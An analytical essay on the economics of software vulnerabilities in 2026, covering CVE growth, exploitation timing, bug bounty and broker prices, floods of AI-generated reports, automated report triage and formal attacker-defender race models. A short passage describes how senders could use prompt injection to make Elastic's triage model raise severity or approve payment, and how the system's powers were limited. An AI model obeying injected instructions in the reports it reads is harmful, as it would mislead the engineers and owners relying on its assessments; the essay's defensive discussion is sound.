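The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts each year how many vulnerabilities will be added to the public CVE catalogue. In February 2026, it predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By November 14, the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on November 13.

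The pace increased sharply after the summer. Zero Day Clock, another tracking site, counted 57,883 new entries in the first eight months. If the two sites count the same way, about 16,000 a month were added after that. At that rate, the year would end with a little over 120,000 entries, just above FIRST's range.

This growth is a poor measure of how many more flaws people are finding. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that publications up to April were 46% above forecast, and that almost all of the excess came from two organizations that had greatly increased their output. (Gamblin gives FIRST's forecast for the year as roughly 43,757, not the median of 59,427.) Zero Day Clock adds that more organizations can now issue entries. But Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the recent growth to searches with AI. Both accounts can be true, because Gamblin's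 covers only the first four months. Anthropic's findings made up only 442 entries by November 9, or about 0.5% of the year's total.

Even an entry for a trivial flaw makes work for defenders, who have to decide whether it affects them. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, used to do part of this work for everyone by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. In April 2026, it announced that it would do this only for entries that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts handled nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said at a conference, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*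 (2026) reports.

At their 2025 speed, NIST's analysts would have covered less than half of the entries published by mid-November 2026. Many organizations now have to do the missing analysis themselves or buy it, so a cost that NIST used to pay once per flaw now falls partly on every organization that uses the software.

### How long each side takes

How much these delays matter depends on how soon attackers use a flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the vulnerabilities were published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Installing fixes faster would have done little to prevent those first attacks. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23.43%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

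Other sources use different samples. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) uses attacks recorded by servers that run the company's free security software. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analyzes the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure from the security company Rapid7.

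| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884, first exploited in 2025 | 29% on or before the day; median 120 days |
| VulnCheck | 495, first half of 2026 | 23% on or before the day; median 80 days |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day; another 27% within a week |
| Pogorelec | Rapid7's data, third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
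| Heaton | 1,656, CISA's catalogue | 13% on or before the day; median 272 days |

The results differ so widely mainly because the samples are different. Heaton's sample includes flaws that were already years old when CISA listed them, and CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack. CrowdSec observes attacks directly, but over less than two years, so its sample probably contains few long delays.

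VulnCheck's figures give mixed evidence on whether attackers are getting faster. The median time fell by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures that hint at a shift towards n-days. The average number of vulnerabilities exploited per month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. If the totals include the zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Cheaper exploit development would have this effect, though the numbers are small and other causes are possible.

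Defenders are taking longer to patch flaws. The median time rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way attackers got in, accounting for 31% of breaches. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* adds that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median therefore probably covers only the flaws that organizations did fix.

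If an organization takes 43 days to install a fix, an exploit that appears after 30 days leaves it exposed for 13 days, while one that appears after a day leaves it exposed for 42. Its exposure more than triples even though it takes no longer to install the fix.

CISA's answer is to concentrate on fewer flaws. Its June 2026 directive to federal agencies, which Cornelißen summarizes in *100.000 CVEs*, sets deadlines according to four questions:

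- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would it give the attacker partial or full control?

In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether an intruder has already broken in. Agencies save work on the flaws that can wait, but Mythos Preview built each of its exploits in the June test in less than three days.

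### Dealing with many flaws at once

The delays would matter less if defenders did not have to handle each flaw separately. Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the supply of bugs would be a more lasting solution than patching faster. They recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploits. Both are modern versions of Anderson's idea that a better compiler might remove half of a product's bugs at once.

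The case for rewriting is strong where memory errors are common. Catanzaro (2026) argues in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* that even experienced developers of GNOME, a Linux desktop, cannot write secure code in unsafe languages such as C, however hard they try. But a memory-safe language does not prevent flaws such as the missing permission check in BountyBench that let customers delete each other's projects. A rewrite also has a large fixed cost, and the old version stays vulnerable wherever people keep using it.

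Protections meant to block whole classes of exploits have a mixed record against the newest models. When Mozilla froze the shared templates for JavaScript objects, it blocked a route that Mythos Preview kept trying. V8's internal sandbox stopped nearly every model in ExploitBench, but Mythos Preview escaped it in more than half of the test environments. A protection that one generation of models can almost never get past may be only moderately difficult for the next.

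Each layer of defense also adds only the cost of one more part to the price of an exploit, because an attacker can develop the parts of a chain separately. Three parts at $2,000 each would cost $6,000, which would not deter a serious attacker. Layers do make the exploit less reliable, because the parts' chances of success multiply. If each of the three works nine times out of ten, the whole chain works 73% of the time. A fix for any one part also breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

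Automatic updates remove most of the user's work. Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart, and Microsoft can install some Windows fixes without one. Automatic updates shorten the patch gap, but they don't shorten the 19 days during which a Firefox fix was public but unreleased. They also suit a browser much better than a hospital scanner or a power plant, where an update that goes wrong may be more dangerous than a delay.

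For systems that cannot take updates, Schneier suggests AI tools that inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable software. Simpler versions already exist. CrowdSec distributes "virtual patches", rules for recognizing attacks on a particular flaw, to hundreds of thousands of servers. These rules need no downtime and no help from the original vendor. But they work only after someone has learned what the attack looks like, and only on traffic that passes through the filter, so they don't protect a camera connected directly to the internet.

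## Bug bounties and exploit markets: what prices reveal

The market prices of flaws and exploits also give some evidence of which parts of the work are still scarce. Software owners pay bug bounties for reports of flaws they want to fix. Exploit brokers and the governments that buy from them pay for working exploits and for secrecy, because they want the flaws to stay unfixed.

### The two price lists

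Google paid more than 700 researchers a record total of over $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The total was over 40% higher than in 2024. At four invitation-only events that year, Google paid about $2.9 million for about 384 reports, or roughly $7,700 each. The average per report ranged from $4,900 at an event in Las Vegas to $12,300 at one on cloud software.

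For exploit market prices, Pesoli and colleagues cite offers that the broker Crowdfense published in 2024. The table compares these with the rewards under Google's current rules for Chrome and Android, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

| What the seller delivers | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error in Chrome | Google | from $500 |
| A full chain of exploits for Chrome | Google | up to $250,000 |
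| A zero-day exploit for Chrome | Crowdfense | up to $3 million |
| Lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip, without a click by the user | Google | up to $1.5 million |
| A zero-day exploit for Android | Crowdfense | up to $5 million |
| A zero-day exploit for WhatsApp or iMessage | Crowdfense | $3 million to $5 million |
| A zero-day exploit for the iPhone | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million |

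For Chrome, the broker's top offer is 12 times Google's. The broker pays more partly because it is buying a better product, a reliable and stealthy exploit that nobody else has. Researchers who sell to Google also get public credit and run no legal risk, so they may accept less. Both offers are advertised maximums, which don't show how often anyone earns them.

Neither list shows what a finding cost to produce. In Xint's test, a model found a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine for $4.24, less than a hundredth of Google's minimum reward for a memory error. Competition pushes a price down towards cost only if several sellers can supply the same thing. Someone who has the only working iPhone exploit can charge what it is worth to the buyer, even if finding it took an afternoon. A researcher may also spend a month on a flaw and earn only $500 for it because Google's own fuzzers would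 have found it the following week.

Costs still affect the brokers' prices indirectly. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the industry who say that prices multiplied because vendors hardened their products and exploits took longer to build. Fewer people could then supply them.

### Routine findings and scarce ones

As flaws become cheaper to find, the price of routine ones should fall. More people can offer them, and an owner who can run the same discovery tools has little reason to pay an outsider more than running them would cost. The price of a complete exploit chain should not fall as long as few people can build one. It might even rise if defenders use the tools to remove the flaws that such chains depend on.

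Google's new rules fit this prediction well. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, it cut its standard Chrome rewards, some to a tenth of the old amount according to researchers, and began phasing out bonuses for certain powerful exploits. It still pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain. On Android, where Google now favors the kinds of flaws that are harder for AI tools to find, the top prize rose from $1 million to $1.5 million. According to SecurityWeek, Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, despite the lower rewards for individual bugs.

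But Google sets these amounts itself, and it changed them because it expected AI to have this effect. They are better evidence of what one large buyer thinks is scarce than of a price negotiated between buyers and sellers. There is also little evidence from the top of the brokers' market. Crowdfense's 2024 offers predate the models that can write browser exploits, so they can't show whether those models have made exploits cheaper to buy.

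HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, has broader data. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and that growth accelerated in the third quarter. Sprague expects routine findings to become harder to earn money from. In HackerOne's survey of researchers, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. An example is a refund process that customers can abuse, which a tool can recognize as a flaw only if it has information about how refunds are supposed to work.

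Total bug bounty payouts are the average payment multiplied by the number of payments, so they can rise while each finding earns less. Sprague (2026) overlooks this in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, which puts payouts for the half-year at more than $47 million and argues that they would be falling if AI were pushing researchers aside. Sprague is chief executive of HackerOne, which depends on owners continuing to pay outside researchers, so this conclusion suits the company's interests.

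The number of reports has grown much faster than payouts. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee 2026), HackerOne's account of the surge, dates it to February 2026 and says that reports across the industry more than doubled. In the third quarter, HackerOne received 130% more reports than a year earlier. If reports doubled while payouts rose 26%, the average payout per report fell by 37%. That average includes reports that owners don't pay for because they are wrong or repeat someone else's, so it doesn't measure the price of a valid finding.

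Duplicate reports can reduce what researchers earn even if the advertised bounty stays the same, because owners usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If ten people run similar tools on the same code and all find the same $1,000 flaw, each earns $100 on average. Lee writes that duplicates are more common in programs that include open-source code, because many researchers scan the same repositories, but gives no rate. How often two people find the same flaw also affects whether a defender's fix comes in time, since one of them may be an attacker.

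### What it costs to read a report

AI has also made worthless reports easier to produce. The curl project offered bounties from April 2019 to the end of January 2026. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards for that period, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg describes the strain on curl's maintainers in *The pressure* (2026).

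Each report typically took three or four members of the security team 30 minutes to three hours each, according to the website CoClaw's summary of Stenberg's posts. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours reading reports for every vulnerability it confirms. At $150 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the invented company, this would cost $4,500 to $36,000, many times the reward itself, although most of the people who read curl's reports are not paid by the hour.

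The sender's calculation is very different. Suppose a report costs $s$ to produce and send, the bounty is $B$, and the owner accepts the report with probability $q$. Sending it is profitable on average if

$$qB > s$$

If a bounty pays $500 and a report costs $1 to produce, sending the report is worthwhile whenever it has a better than 1 in 500 chance of being valid. If every report had only that chance and each took $75 of an engineer's time to read, the owner would spend $37,500 on reading for each real flaw. Careful searching can also be profitable. In BountyBench, the best agent at detection found flaws worth about 30 times what its model time cost.

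Several programs have closed or stopped paying, though not all for the same reason:

- **curl** ended its bounty because so few reports were real.
- **Nextcloud**, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of the large number of invalid AI-generated reports, as heise online's *Due to AI* reports.
- **The Internet Bug Bounty**, a fund that paid for flaws in open-source software, including curl, stopped taking submissions on March 27, 2026. It had reserved 80% of its rewards for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. The notice from HackerOne, which hosts the program, says that AI is expanding discovery, and points to the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.
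- **Node.js**, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, then had to pause its own bounties. The volunteer project had no other money for them, according to Node.js.
- **Google** suspended its bounty program for open-source software in early October, as Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, wrote. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, specifies that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through this program, and that it considered many of the automated submissions invalid.

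Better reports would solve Nextcloud's problem, but not the Internet Bug Bounty's. Paying four times as much for finding flaws as for fixing them made sense when finding them was harder. Google has already shifted some emphasis to fixes on Android, where it now strongly encourages researchers to include a proposed fix in their reports.

### What happened after curl stopped paying

Without a bounty, nobody has a financial reason to send curl a doubtful report. The flood of reports dried up at first, but then reports came back, and they were better. In April, Stenberg (2026) declared in *High-Quality Chaos* that the era of junk reports was over. According to a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, while the volume had doubled again.

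Curl ended its bounty in January and the better reports began around March, so its experience can't separate the effect of ending the bounty from that of changes in tooling. When someone on social media asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Not every bounty had drawn a flood of reports in 2025. HackerOne's figures for that period showed curl's reports rising sharply, while those to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly.

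By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, without paying for them. Many of the senders must have had motives other than payment. Finding a flaw in famous software brings a researcher recognition and advertises the tool used to find it.

Higher-quality reports did not reduce the work, because a real vulnerability needs a fix, an investigation of when the flaw first appeared, and a public advisory, while a false report only needs to be refuted. Stenberg was spending almost entire days on this work. In July 2026, the project accepted no vulnerability reports (Feedbagel, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*). Reports that don't describe vulnerabilities can still be useful. According to Stenberg, about 43% of those from earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug.

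### Deposits, reputation, proof and automatic screening

One remedy is to make senders pay for bad reports. If a sender loses a deposit $d$ whenever the owner rejects a report, sending it is worthwhile only if

$$q > \frac{s + d}{B + d}$$

In the $500 example, a $50 deposit raises the necessary chance of success from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 11. People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge a small entry fee, which would discourage bad reports in a similar way. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. A deposit would have the same drawbacks, and it would also give owners a reason to reject good reports unless someone else held the money.

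Reputation can discourage bad reports without a fee, provided that senders can't start again under another name. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't help much either, because they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne has since made identity checks compulsory for bounty programs. It also puts reports from researchers with a good record first, and Sprague acknowledges that the others wait longer. This is hard on newcomers, who may have found something serious but have no record yet.

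Requiring proof with bug reports discourages guesses and makes the reports easier to review. AI has made long, detailed write-ups effortless, so Google now wants short Chrome reports with an input that reproduces the bug and anything else its engineers need to check it. XBOW, an AI tool for testing systems, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits its success to checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

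curl's most serious flaw of 2026 is a good example of what proof can do. An Anthropic researcher reported it on September 15 with a complete set-up for reproducing it, and the security team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg, whose *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) explains how outsiders can help judge curl's less severe reports, asks every reporter for such a reproducer and, if possible, a fix. Otherwise the maintainers have to write the test themselves.

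Proof is harder to standardize for flaws that don't cause a crash. Nextcloud asks for screenshots and manual verification, but a screenshot of a customer's refund doesn't establish that the customer wasn't entitled to it. A reproducer can also demonstrate a real flaw that doesn't matter in practice. Stenberg complains of AI-made examples that combine curl's options in ways no application would. The project can't simply ignore minor flaws, because someone else may publish the CVE entry through the system's appeals process.

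The remaining option is to automate the reading. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading all of them would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that assesses a report for about $2. It works in three steps:

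1. A model summarizes the claim, checks it against Elastic's own rules, and asks who could realistically carry out the attack and what they would gain.
2. A separate review forms its own opinion from the original report before it sees the first assessment. If the two disagree fundamentally, the report goes straight to an engineer.
3. If the report seems worth testing, the system follows the reporter's steps on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. About 70% of reports never get this far.

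The system's decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. But engineers close most reports without accepting them, so a system that rejected everything would also match them most of the time. Precision, the share of the system's acceptances that engineers had also accepted, is more informative. Tuning raised it from 52% to 68% on a sample of 300 reports. Wrongly rejecting a report can be worse than wrongly accepting one, since it may leave a real flaw open, so an engineer still makes every final decision. If that takes ten minutes at $150 an hour, each report costs about $27, compared with $75 to $150 without the system.

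Elastic also had to protect the system against prompt injection, since a sender could try to make the model raise the severity or approve a payment. The model therefore cannot reply to the sender or pay anyone, and its output goes to a person first.

HackerOne goes further and lets its agents close clear cases, such as spam and duplicates, without human review. The agents handle close to half of all reports, and Lee says they are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. If the sender objects, a person reviews the report. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

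When reports are screened faster, more valid findings reach the people who have to fix them. HackerOne (2026) reports that critical vulnerabilities now get fixed 61% faster than two years ago, but that the backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this result because it sells services for managing the backlog, but curl's maintainers, who have no such interest, describe the same pressure.

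### When theft pays ten times as much

Attackers' and defenders' rewards are unusually easy to compare for smart contracts, because an exploit pays the thief directly. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculate that an attacker with an AI agent breaks even if an exploit can take about $6,000, while a bounty hunter breaks even only if it could take about $60,000.

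The gap follows directly from the size of the bounty. Let $K$ be the expected cost of finding one exploitable flaw, $V$ the amount an exploit could take, and $b$ the share of that amount that the owner pays as a bounty. The thief profits if $V > K$. The honest searcher profits if $bV > K$, or

$$V > \frac{K}{b}$$

The cost of a search, $K$, is the same for an attacker and an honest searcher. If $K$ is $6,000 and the bounty is a tenth of the potential loss, the honest searcher breaks even when the potential loss is $60,000.

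| Amount an exploit could take | Thief's expected profit | Honest searcher's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | −$3,000 | −$5,700 |
| $20,000 | $14,000 | −$4,000 |
| $60,000 | $54,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $194,000 | $14,000 |

Between $6,000 and $60,000, only thieves have a financial reason to search. If AI made the search ten times cheaper, this range would fall to between $600 and $6,000, and the two thresholds would still differ by a factor of ten. Honest searchers could then afford to examine contracts that had interested only thieves, and thieves would start on smaller ones.

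The model leaves out the thief's risk of arrest and the difficulty of laundering the money. In the model, both sides also need a finished exploit, although an owner may pay for less than that. Both simplifications make theft look somewhat more attractive than it is. But an owner can dispute a report or refuse to pay, whereas a successful thief already has the money.

For large contracts, a 10% bounty is still a lot of money. In the simulation by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview took an average of $2.9 million per contract. The bounty on that amount would be about $290,000, far more than the search is likely to cost. But real attackers had already chosen to rob those contracts, so the contracts were probably more lucrative than most.

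Owners can narrow the gap by paying a larger share. At 30%, the honest searcher's threshold falls to $20,000, but the owner pays three times as much for every flaw that someone would have reported anyway. An owner can also run the search before putting any money into the contract. Because this protects the whole amount, a $6,000 search is worth its cost on any contract that could lose more than $12,000, if a thief would otherwise find the flaw half the time.

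## A simple model of the race when both sides automate

Automation makes it cheaper for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws, but the balance between them may shift even if their costs fall equally. In a few simple models, the outcome depends on the number of flaws, how often both sides find the same ones, and above all how long a fix takes to reach users.

### More searching on both sides

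Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when an attacker and a defender both search harder for flaws in the same software. They concluded that this helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their model counts the zero-days an attacker can expect to hold, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains $N$ flaws and each unit of effort finds one. If the attacker spends $a$ and the defender spends $d$, neither of them more than $N$, the expected number of zero-days is

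$$Z = a \cdot \frac{N - d}{N}$$

The attacker finds $a$ flaws, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
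| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in a thinly held border but not through a fully manned one. They doubt that the pattern holds for missiles fired at a ship, because the defender probably can't fill the air with interceptors. If so, more missiles on both sides would only help the attacker.

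The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if discoveries are correlated or returns diminish. But if returns diminish as steeply as they do in fuzzing, the phase that favors the defender comes very late. If each new flaw takes twice as much effort as the last, an attacker who matches the defender's effort can expect to hold about one zero-day at any level of effort, until even the rarest flaws run out.

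The result also depends on defenders making the investment, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out. And the model leaves out remediation, because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it.

### A race for one flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, look at a single flaw that both sides are trying to find. They have AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to any software. Each side searches at random and is as likely to succeed on one day as on the next. If the attacker finds such flaws at an average rate of $A$ a year and the defender at a rate of $D$, the attacker is first with probability

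$$\frac{A}{A + D}$$

Making both sides ten times faster multiplies the top and the bottom by ten, so the probability stays the same.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender who finds the flaw first also neutralizes it immediately. Real fixes take time. If a fixed delay $t$ passes between the defender's discovery and the installation of the fix, the defender is safe with probability

$$P_{safe} = \frac{D}{A + D} \cdot e^{-At}$$

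The first factor is the chance that the defender finds the flaw first. The second is the chance that the attacker, who is still searching, doesn't find it during the delay. The published model doesn't include this delay, and the numbers in the next table are invented. The last column is an average over all outcomes, counting those where the defender is safe as zero.

| Case | $A$ | $D$ | Delay | Defender safe | Average time the attacker has the flaw before the fix |
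|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 39% | 7.7 months |
| Both search ten times faster | 10 | 10 | 3 months | 4% | 3 months |
| Delay also ten times shorter | 10 | 10 | 9 days | 39% | 23 days |
| Only the defender searches faster | 1 | 10 | 3 months | 71% | 21 days |
| Only the attacker searches faster | 10 | 1 | 3 months | 0.7% | 13.8 months |

Making both sides search ten times faster cuts the defender's chance of being safe from 39% to 4%, because the attacker can do ten times as much searching in the same three months. Better searching by the defender can't make up for this, since even a defender who found the flaw on the first day would be safe only 8% of the time.

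The last column is less discouraging. When both sides speed up, the attacker gets hold of the flaw more often but has less time to use it. How much the shorter time helps the defender depends on the attack. It hinders a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year much more than a thief who needs only an afternoon to copy a customer database.

The formula overstates the defender's chances in the period between a fix's publication and its installation, because it treats the attacker's search speed as constant until the fix is installed. Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. If they then needed a day on average to find the flaw, a patch gap of one week would leave the defender with less than a 0.1% chance of installing the fix first. The formula therefore fits best where owners can install a fix before anyone else sees it, as with a web service that runs on the company's own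 servers.

In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because an attacker who has found a flaw still needs to build an exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, found that human specialists took a median of 22 days to do this. AI models have since cut that time to hours for some flaws.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose the defender gets a new tool three months before the attacker. Searching alone during that time, the defender finds the flaw with probability $1 - e^{-Dh}$, where $h$ is the length of the head start. The probability is 22% at the old search speed and 92% at the new one.

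The defender also has to install the fix. In this model, a head start for the defender exactly cancels an installation delay of the same length, so the race is even if both are three months. In the next table, the delay stays at three months and only who starts first changes.

| Head start | Defender safe at the old speed | Defender safe when both are ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, 3 months | 30% | 0.3% |
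| None | 39% | 4% |
| Defender, 3 months | 50% | 50% |
| Defender, 6 months | 61% | 96% |

Three months of early access gains the defender 11 percentage points at the old speed and 46 at the new speed, where another three months adds as much again. Faster tools make early access much more valuable to either side. But defenders lose most of the benefit of a head start if they use it only to search for flaws and don't begin installing fixes until attackers get the tool.

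### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain in the later phase only if they can exhaust the supply of flaws. Early studies disagreed about whether they can. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. If they do, fixing flaws barely reduces the supply. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) found that the supply was shrinking in OpenBSD, the operating system in which Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw. A larger dataset confirmed the decline but showed that it began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated.

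Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, such as never breaking a security rule. Spring concludes that nobody can list all of a program's vulnerabilities, and recommends fast patching and resilient systems over trying to find every flaw.

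The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem doesn't resolve the economic question. It rules out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. It also doesn't affect the cost of finding the next flaw, and that cost matters more if, as Gaynor argues, defenders can win without flawless software.

New code also adds flaws. The average number of open flaws equals the number introduced each year multiplied by the average time, in years, that each stays open. In an invented example, developers introduce 20 flaws a year, and each takes a year to find and three months to fix, so an average of 25 are open. If AI makes both programming and searching ten times faster but fixing still takes three months, developers introduce 200 flaws a year, each stays open for a little over four months, and the average rises to 70. It returns to 25 only if fixing also becomes ten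 times faster.

Code written by different models may contain many of the same mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares the output of three models and lists 17 vulnerabilities, nine of which appeared in code from all three. An attacker or defender who learns to recognize one of these mistakes can look for it in many programs.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the number of possible attacks is fixed, defenders who test repeatedly will eventually block all of them, provided that the testing always has some chance of reaching each attack, the fixes work and later updates don't undo them. They also prove that if new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders will eventually block any particular attack, but there may always be others they haven't blocked.

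Defenders can close all the attacks much faster when each fix closes a whole family of them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing hits one at random. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, closing them all one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one fix closes a family, it takes about 29 rounds. This is why adopting a memory-safe language can do more than a long series of individual repairs.

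### How often two parties find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the chance that a second party independently finds the same vulnerability within a given time. Fixing a flaw protects few people when this rate is low, because attackers would probably have found a different flaw. A high rate makes the fix much more useful, but the fix has to arrive soon.

The two best-known estimates date from 2017, before language models could do this work. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Others had found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a given stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

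*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead looked for duplicates among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers. Of these, 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, with Firefox at 14%. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The paper's first version gave rates about three points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's own fuzzing system and repeated reports from the same person.

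Neither study measures how often an adversary finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to the RAND study and adds that RAND's dataset is small and may be unusual. The counts by Herr and colleagues are also limited because people stop reporting a flaw once the owner has fixed it. Both methods therefore probably miss some rediscoveries.

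Still, the RAND figure suggests that the invented rate of one discovery a year was much too high for the period before AI. A 5.7% chance per year corresponds to $A \approx 0.06$. At that rate, someone else would find a known flaw during a three-month delay only 1.5% of the time. This would rise to 14% if searching became ten times faster, and to 77% if it became a hundred times faster. Slow fixing used to be fairly safe as long as the flaw stayed secret, and only a very large speed-up in searching would change that much.

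Reports from Linux maintainers suggest that the rate has risen a lot. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. Duplicates arrived daily, which Tarreau calls "something that never happened before". Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May that people were finding identical flaws with similar AI tools. The project now treats flaws found with AI as public from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes Torvalds's reason, which is that such flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret".

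Shared tools are only one possible cause of the rise in duplicate reports. The number of reports grew about twentyfold, so the number of pairs that could match grew about 400-fold. Duplicates would have become common even if any two searchers overlapped no more than before. Whether attackers use similar tools or grow in number, one of them is more likely to find an unfixed flaw, so the cause matters little to the defender.

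Tests on the models themselves show only partial overlap:

- *HoF-Bench* (2026) gives models the files containing real flaws that AI had already found. The models could find most of these flaws again, but no single run found most of them. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the same number of runs over different models helped more, because their blind spots differ.
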